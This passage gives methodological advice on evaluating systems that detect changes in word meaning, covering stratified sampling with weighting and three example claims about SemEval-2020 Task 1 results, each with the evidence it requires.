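A small random sample may also contain too few changed words. Organisers can solve this by sampling some groups more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a screening system picks out 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and 30% of those 1,000 have changed, compared with 1% of the rest. A random sample of 300 words would contain about 12 changed words, while 150 words from each group would contain about 46. To estimate accuracy for the whole vocabulary, the organisers would weight the first group's accuracy by 0.1 and the second's by 0.9. Sampling this way makes the estimate of overall accuracy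 less precise but gives a much better estimate of how many changes a system finds.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

The following wordings, with invented figures, show how the required evidence grows with the strength of the claim.

*"On the 37 English words of SemEval-2020 Task 1, system A labelled 27 correctly and system B 24."* This describes a result, so it needs no confidence interval. The paper should give the version of the labels and texts and the number of variants of A tried.

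The claim "For English nouns and verbs that occur at least 100 times in both periods, A's accuracy is 5 points higher than B's (95% interval 1.5 to 8.5)" requires a random sample of such words, or one with known selection probabilities. An interval this narrow requires about 625 words if the systems differ on a fifth of them. Researchers would also need to compare the systems word by word, fix A's settings before seeing the labels, and have some of the words annotated again to show that the labels are reliable.

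*"A is better than B at detecting changes in word meaning."* This claim needs the same kind of evidence as the second claim, but from several unrelated languages. A's lead should also hold under another labelling procedure and in a search of a whole vocabulary, and it should disappear when the researchers shuffle the word's uses between periods. If they have tested A only on European languages, they should say so when they make the claim.
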